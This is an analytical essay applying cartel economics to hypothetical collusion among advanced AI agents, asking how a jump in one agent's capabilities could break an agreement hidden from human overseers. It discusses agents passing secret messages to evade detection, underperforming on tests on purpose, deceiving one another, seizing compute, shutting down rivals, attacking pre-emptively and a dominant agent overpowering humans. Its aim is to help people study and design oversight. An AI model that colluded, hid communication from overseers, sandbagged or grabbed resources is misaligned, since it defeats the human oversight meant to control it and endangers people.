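People who worry about advanced AI often expect several systems to collude against the humans overseeing them. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that designers can prevent this, even if the systems are far more capable than people, and he reprints the argument in a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. Collusion is easier, he writes, among a few actors with similar histories and goals who communicate freely and can observe one another's repeated decisions. It is also easier if the plan still works when some actors refuse to join. He thinks designers would want varied systems with opposing tasks anyway, because these give better answers and catch one another's mistakes.

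Most of these conditions are familiar from the study of cartels. Drexler also writes that collusion tends to get harder as the actors' capabilities become more diverse, which is the closest he comes to the claim about jumps. But he is thinking of differences that designers build in from the start, and of systems that might give deceptive answers rather than divide up resources. Drexler does not make the inference from cartels that a jump could break an existing agreement.

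Critics of his proposal reply that systems much smarter than their designers would notice that they all do better by cooperating. They could predict one another's choices by modelling one another's reasoning, and would find a way round the designers' obstacles. This is a reasonable objection to a plan that depends on clever agents failing to see that they could make a deal. It suggests that very capable agents might be good at renegotiating their shares, but it doesn't show that an agent would keep to the old terms once a jump in its capabilities meant they no longer suited it.

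*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, defines AI collusion broadly as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. It argues that agents built on the same model might cooperate even in a single encounter, because each can reason that the other will probably choose as it does. A jump in one agent's capabilities would weaken that reasoning by making the agents less alike. The survey also explains that bargaining can fail when agents are unsure of one another's capabilities, because each has to weigh better terms against the risk of a refusal. Smarter agents will not necessarily solve this problem, since it comes from their incentives.

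The tests that Hammond and colleagues report are weak evidence about lasting agreements. In one, 15 language models had to share fishing grounds, pastures and limits on pollution, and even the best avoided exhausting the resource only 54% of the time. In another, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to a second model without detection in 26% of attempts, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. Secret messages would help agents hide an agreement from their overseers. These models are now old, and none was given a sudden advantage partway through a test.

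### From cartel terms to agents

The table sets out the comparison, which is again an inference from cartels.

| In a cartel | Among AI agents | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Unit cost | What an agent can do with a given amount of compute and time | Greater capability can also open up entirely new actions |
| Quota | Agreed share of compute, tasks or influence | An agent can use its compute to improve itself |
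| Exit payoff | What the agent would get by acting alone | Humans may be able to take it away |
| Side payment | Compute, code or help with a task | Code costs almost nothing to copy |
| Price war | Refusing to cooperate, cutting off compute, sabotage, or telling the humans | Some of these could disable an agent for good |
| ρ, the chance of a drastic innovation | Chance that an agent jumps before the others can respond | It may depend on how the agents divided the compute |
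| δ, the weight on future profit | How much the agent values later outcomes | An agent may expect its developer to replace it soon |

Of the things agents might agree to divide, compute is the least like an ordinary sales quota. Selling more bromine doesn't give a firm a better process, but an agent with more compute can run more experiments and may find one. Each concession of compute therefore makes another demand more likely, as in Powell's case of two sides bargaining over a source of power. An agreement about tasks or influence is closer to a sales quota, although tasks that earn money can also pay for compute.

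A simple calculation gives an idea of how large a jump would have to be. Two agents share a resource equally. If the agreement ends they fight over it, and each can expect to win a part proportional to its capability. The fight destroys a fraction *c* of the resource. An agent *k* times as capable as the other does better by fighting than by keeping its half if

(1 − *c*) × *k*/(*k* + 1) > 1/2.

If a fight destroys a fifth of the resource, the condition holds once *k* is above about 1.67. At *k* = 3, the stronger agent can expect 60% of the resource from a fight and the weaker one 20%, so both would prefer any split that gives the stronger agent between 60% and 80%. The width of this range always equals the share a fight would destroy. A bigger jump in capability changes which splits both agents would prefer to a fight, but such splits exist as long as fighting destroys some of the resource.

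The threat to tell the humans has no close counterpart in a price war. A cost lead protects a firm when prices fall, but it would not protect an agent whose operators learned that it had been colluding. They might restrict the most capable agent first. The weaker agents could then use the threat to keep larger shares than their capabilities would otherwise get them. The threat is believable only if exposure would hurt the informer less than the agent it reports. Humans could reduce the harm to the informer by offering leniency, as American prosecutors do in cartel cases.

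### Better algorithms

An agent's capabilities could jump because it finds a better algorithm, which lets it do more with the compute it already has. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves in AI development. It defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level. One estimate is that efficiency triples every year for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Two others, covering the whole training process, are that it rises by a factor of 3.5 or 10 each year. Another study of pretraining found a yearly factor of only 1.5 for small models and 2.5 for the largest.

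Even specialists disagree widely about the size of past improvements. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used for recent models, so researchers have to infer the efficiency of the algorithms from the results. Agents would have a similar problem if one of them started doing better work, because the others might not know whether it had a new algorithm or more compute.

An algorithm is easier to copy than a chemical plant. Anyone who gets the code can use it, and a rival that only hears the idea may be able to rebuild it. This makes the method easy to share, but it also gives the innovator a reason to keep it secret, because proving that it has a better method may mean revealing part of it.

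The other agents cannot take back the innovator's idea, but they may be able to deny the innovator the compute that makes it valuable. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. With both at 2, capability is 4. Raising only *A* to 20 leaves capability at 4, while raising both to 20 increases it to 400. Under the more usual assumption that capability depends on *A* × *T*, the better algorithm would raise that product tenfold without any more compute.

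The evidence that algorithms have improved faster at large scale gives some support to the first formula. But Cunningham and colleagues caution that developers may have found algorithms that need a lot of compute because they were using more of it every year. An agent stuck with a small share of compute would have good reason to look for algorithms that need less.

### More compute

An agent that gains only more compute is more like a cartel member that adds capacity than one that finds a cheaper process. If the agents have agreed on shares of compute, an agent that gets extra has either broken the agreement or found a supply outside it. If they have agreed on tasks or influence instead, extra compute can make an agent more capable without breaking the agreement.

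Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. An agent with a fixed percentage of the chips would share in this growth, but an agent limited to a fixed number would soon have reason to complain. Percentage shares therefore remove one source of strain, though they don't address differences in what the agents can do with each chip.

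New data centres are hard to hide because they need land, chips and a great deal of electricity, but what happens inside them is easier to conceal. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, which outsiders would have struggled to discover on their own. Agents would need reliable records of one another's compute use, much as the citric acid producers needed sales figures.

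Compute is also slow to copy and fairly easy to withhold. A rival that wants as many chips has to buy or rent them, then find the power to run them. At least for now, humans own the compute that agents would be dividing, and they can also block new supply. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

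### Self-improvement

An agent that improves itself could turn a small lead into a large one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes one test of what models can already contribute. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

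This test has a fixed goal and an exact score, which suits current models. In a more open-ended test, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and closed 97% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals are worth pursuing.

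The important question for an agreement is whether a lead would grow by itself. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They estimate that making algorithms about 15% more efficient adds one ECI point. Rough historical figures suggest that a 15% rise in research effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient. So if one more ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%, each round of progress can produce another of the same size, and progress speeds up without extra people or chips.

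Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per ECI point. They took a poll in which Anthropic researchers said Claude made them about four times as productive, and spread that increase over the 16 ECI points Claude gained after February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, and so does Anthropic. But the 9% is an average, and the effect of each extra point is probably rising.

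If two agents have equal compute and separate algorithms, the same threshold should determine whether one agent's lead shrinks or grows, although this is a further inference from the model. Below the threshold, an agent's algorithms improve more slowly as they get better, so the agent behind gradually catches up, while above it the leading agent pulls further ahead. Even below the threshold, the lead can grow if the leading agent uses it to win a larger share of compute.

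*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes other limits. An improvement takes time to lead to better research, and part of the gain may be lost along the way. Progress also gets harder as capability rises, and bottlenecks can stop a spurt early. For example, if training requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute and AI can improve only one, it can cut the total compute by at most half.

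Cunningham and colleagues think a jump is more likely at first in narrow skills with results that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. A jump in coding skill might upset an agreement about coding tasks. It would affect an agreement about political influence less, unless the agent could use that skill to get into systems that others control.

Self-improvement would be hard for the other agents to see. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview before its release, so outsiders learned of its abilities later than the company did. To catch up, a rival would have to obtain the improved model or repeat the work that produced it. Withholding compute could be effective because research needs so much of it. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 was used for experiments rather than final training runs. An improvement would take time to produce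 benefits, which would give the others some time to act if they knew about it.

### How long leads have lasted

Leads among today's models are mostly short. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks. These figures are for individual models, so a company that replaces its own leading model may stay ahead for longer.

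Models further behind the frontier take longer to catch up. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch AI counts only American models at the frontier in that period.

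A delay of a few months also creates a larger capability gap than it used to. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks models can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, so a model four months behind can handle tasks about half as long.

The ECI gaps translate very roughly into the terms of the fighting example. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling a model's effective compute (its compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency) adds about 4.5 points, so a gap of 8 points corresponds to about 3.4 times the effective compute. If an agent's strength in a fight rose in proportion to effective compute, it would reject an equal split once it was 3.3 points ahead.

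In the spring of 2026, Epoch AI scored GPT-5.5 at 158, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 157, Claude Opus 4.7 at 156 and Meta's Muse Spark at 155. The best open-weight model in its table, Kimi K2.6, scored 152. By this measure, the closed models were just about close enough for equal shares, but Kimi K2.6 was too far behind. However, the margins of error are wider than the gaps (GPT-5.5's score could be anywhere from 155 to 166), and nobody has shown that fighting strength increases with effective compute.

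The frequent changes at the top also give an upper limit for ρ. Seventeen changes in a little over two years imply a roughly 45% chance of a change each month. If each change had wiped out the other agents, an agreement whose members took a month to respond to cheating would need a discount factor of about 0.9. If they responded within a week, a discount factor below 0.6 would be enough. But most changes were small and the losers soon recovered, so the true ρ for a drastic jump must be far lower.

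All these figures describe companies' models, none of which is known to be party to an agreement of this kind. Companies catch up partly by hiring one another's staff, studying one another's products and raising money, which agents might not be able to do. Agents in a successful agreement might also invest less in improving themselves, as Engel's model predicts for firms. Many agents run on the same few models, so a developer's new release could improve thousands of them at once, possibly including every agent in an agreement.

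### Agents that can check, copy or join one another

Some obstacles that stop firms from rewriting their quotas might not stop AI agents. An innovating firm has trouble proving that its costs have fallen, but an agent might be able to let others test it or inspect its code. Hammond and colleagues describe proposals in which an agent reveals private information only if it is guaranteed that the information will not be used to make it worse off. They note that if proof is easy, agents with good news will reveal it, and the others can draw conclusions about any agent that stays silent.

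They also say that this kind of mutual transparency has no practical applications yet. A large neural network is code in a sense, but nobody can tell from reading it what the network will do in a new situation. Inspection may also stop being mutual after a jump in capability. The innovator might understand the weaker agents well and still deceive them, since differences in size and training data may make it easier for one model to mislead another. An agent that expects the others to punish or restrict it for becoming stronger would also have a reason to do badly on a test on purpose.

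Agents that could bind themselves would not need a court to enforce their agreements. They could agree at the start that shares will change with measured capability, so they would not have to renegotiate after each jump. They would then argue about the measure, and every agent would try to score well on it. But Hammond and colleagues point out that an agent that can make binding promises can also make binding threats, and that agents might rush to commit before the others do. A member that had irrevocably promised to attack anyone who left would have to attack even if the others would rather negotiate.

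Because algorithms can be copied, the innovator could also give the other agents its new one and restore equality at almost no cost, much as the European bottle makers reportedly bought the Owens machine together. But like a firm, it might prefer to keep its lead. It could instead let the others use the improved model in return for a share of their earnings, like the royalty in the earlier example. They would probably want some protection, though, because the innovator could cut off their access at any time.

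The agents might even merge. Firms do this by paying the owners of the weaker company, but an agent may have no use for money. Two agents could in principle build a single successor that pursues both sets of goals, giving more weight to the stronger agent's. This is speculative, and it works only if both can check what they have built. Hammond and colleagues discuss how a group could start to behave as one agent without merging, as termites build a mound that no single termite could plan.

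The parallel fails completely if the agents never had separate interests. Copies of one model that all want the same outcome are like several plants with one owner. When one plant becomes cheaper to run, the owner moves production there, and there is no other owner to object. A capability jump in one copy would likewise make the group stronger. Real agents built on the same model may not share goals in this way, particularly if they work for different users or have different information.

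### When the jump leaves nothing to compete for

A drastic innovation can win a firm all of its rivals' customers, but it doesn't give the firm control over the rivals themselves. They can still close their plants, sell their property and try another business, and the law protects them while they do so. Agents dividing compute may have no such protection. After a large enough jump in capability, one of them might take the others' compute, change their instructions or shut them down.

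In the fighting example, suppose one agent becomes ten times as capable as the other and can win so easily that a fight would destroy only 2% of the resource. It can then expect about 89% of the resource from fighting, and the weaker agent about 9%. A deal is still possible, but only the remaining 2% is left to bargain over, so a small misjudgement on either side could prevent it. The weaker agent would also have no way to enforce the deal later.

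An expected jump in capabilities could be more dangerous for agents than for firms. A firm can't stop a rival's cheaper process from arriving by starting a price war, but an agent that deletes a rival's model or locks the rival out of its data centre may remove the threat permanently. Agents about to fall behind would then have a reason to attack before the jump. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this problem with the hypothesis that Germany's fear of a rising Russia helped to cause the First World War.

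Secrecy therefore has mixed effects. If the others do not see a jump coming, they cannot strike first, but they are also more likely to make demands the innovator will refuse. Dow became stronger over eight years in full view of his distributors, whereas a self-improving agent might become stronger in months, and the other agents might find out only when it left the group.

### What a split would do for the humans outside

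Buyers benefited when the bromine pool broke up, because Dow and his rivals cut prices to compete for their business. Humans would benefit in the same way only if the agents needed something from them. At present the agents would, since people own the chips, supply the electricity and can switch off a data centre. An innovating agent that wanted more compute than its partners would allow might offer to work for humans on better terms. The weaker agents might ask humans for protection and offer information about the agents' agreement in exchange.

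Either offer would be worth having, but humans would have trouble judging it. An agent that has just lost its share has a motive to accuse the others, whether or not the accusation is true. The innovator may promise to cooperate while it needs human help, then stop cooperating once it has enough compute of its own. Humans would do better to insist on benefits they could check immediately, such as records of what the agents had agreed, and to keep control of the compute while they investigated.

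If the agents fought instead of looking for human partners, people could easily be worse off than under the agreement. Unlike a price war, an attack on a rival's data centre doesn't make anything cheaper. Agents might break into systems that people rely on, or threaten those systems to put pressure on one another. The damage would depend on what the agents controlled when they split. Two agents that write software could do much less harm than two that run power grids.

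The innovator could also win outright. Bromide buyers had only a few years of low prices before Dow rebuilt the cartel on his own terms. A dominant agent could put humans in a similar position without needing partners. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if AI progress accelerates, even small differences in skill between AI developers could become large differences in power. Humans might find several colluding agents easier to deal with than one dominant agent, if the colluding agents had to watch one another and any of them could expose the rest.

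Some people would rather prevent the lead from arising. Willison (2026) reprints a June thread by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, addressed to people who want to slow AI progress. Howard argues that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for research on more advanced AI, and should let everyone else use it. This would stop the leader from pulling further ahead. Howard accused Anthropic of doing the opposite.

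His proposal concerns companies. If it were applied to AI agents, equal capabilities would make them less likely to dominate one another, but might also make it easier for them to keep an agreement that excludes humans. Drexler's list suggests that people can keep agents equal without making collusion so easy, by giving them opposing tasks, limiting what they can say to one another, and using a variety of critics, any one of which might disrupt a secret deal. People would then be protected by agents they had set against each other from the beginning, and wouldn't have to rely on the winner of a later split being friendly.
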